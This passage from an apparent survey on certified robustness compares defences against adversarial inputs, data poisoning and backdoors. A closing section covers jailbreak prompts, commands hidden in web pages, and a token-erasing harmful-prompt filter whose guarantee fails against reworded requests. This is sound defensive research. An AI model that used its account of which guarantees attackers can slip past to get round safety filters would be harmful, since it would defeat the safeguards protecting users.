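Dividing the features instead of the training examples gave better results on this task. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) introduces a method that gives each model only some of the features, so changing one feature, in training or in use, affects only one model. The method let through 0.72% of the malware and had 76.41% clean accuracy. However, it doesn't cover changed labels or inserted examples, and it could not certify any answers in one image test where each model saw only four pixels.

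Smoothing can replace the verifier. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines N partition models with Gaussian noise on the test image. Let p be the winner's share of votes over all models and noisy copies. If the attacker adds or removes R training examples, at most a share q = R/N of the models changes. In the worst case, all of these had voted for the winner. For a test-time change of ℓ2 size ‖δ‖, the winner keeps at least

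(1 − q)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p)/(1 − q)) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the vote, and the prediction is safe while this exceeds 1/2. With 100 models, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64 without poisoning, 0.59 with five changed examples and 0.42 with 20. It reaches zero at 40.

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) extends interval bounds through both training and prediction, which gives a deterministic guarantee for a single network. The guarantee covers an attacker who can slightly change every value in every training image and in the test image. In telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with changes of up to 0.0001, the method certified 60% of images when training from scratch, while guessing would get about 50% right. The permitted change is about a fortieth of one brightness step, too small for an ordinary image file to store.

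Other joint certificates also cover only small attacks. With the CIFAR-10 training set split into 100 parts, PECAN can cover at most 25 replaced images, and in the main experiments the test-time attacker could change only one input value. More powerful verifiers are slow because they have to check every model. One took 42 minutes to certify a single Tiny ImageNet picture for 100 networks.

Joint certificates also hold only for particular kinds of change. In *BagFlip*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni train about 1,000 models on noisy samples of the data to certify predictions against changes to a few values or labels. Lorenz and colleagues compared this method with FullCert, which covers tiny changes to every value, and found that neither guarantee extended to the threat the other covers.

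### Which defence covers which threat

The table marks protection as proved, measured or absent. "Proved" includes certificates that hold with high confidence.

| Defence | Pixel changes in the chosen norm | Other norms | Rotations and shifts | Changed training data | Backdoor with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on pixel changes | Measured | Measured, often weak | Measured, very weak | Measured for small image changes | Measured, sometimes harmful |
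| Pixel certificates, including smoothing | Proved | Proved at a smaller radius | Absent | Absent | Proved if the trigger fits inside the radius |
| Training on transformed images | Absent | Absent | Measured | Absent | Absent |
| Super-DeepG | Absent | Absent | Proved | Absent | Absent |
| Sever | Absent | Absent | Absent | Proved on average, under conditions | Absent |
| Spectral signatures | Absent | Absent | Absent | Measured | Measured, but attackers can evade it |
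| Partition votes | Absent | Absent | Absent | Proved | Proved against the poison, not the trigger |
| Joint certificates | Proved at small sizes | Depends on the method | Absent | Proved at small sizes | Proved at small sizes |

### Text prompts

Researchers haven't agreed on what an attacker may change in a prompt to a language model. Some text certificates count edited words, which is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. A paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. A model certified against one-word edits could therefore have to give the same answer to two opposite instructions, and still have no guarantee against the paraphrase.

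Attackers often have no original prompt to stay close to. Someone trying to get harmful instructions from a chatbot can write the whole prompt, and someone who hides commands in a web page can make them as long as they like. The set of permitted inputs then contains every possible text. A model that gave the same answer to all of them would be useless, so a guarantee has to restrict the output instead, for example by ensuring that the model never reveals a password.

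Some defences cover a narrower set of attacks so that their protection can be proved. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a filter for harmful prompts to which an attacker has added up to a fixed number of tokens at the end. The filter deletes tokens from the end one at a time, checks each shortened version with a safety classifier, and rejects the prompt if the classifier flags any of them. One of those versions is the original harmful request, so the added text can't hide it from a classifier that would have flagged it alone. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request instead of adding to it.
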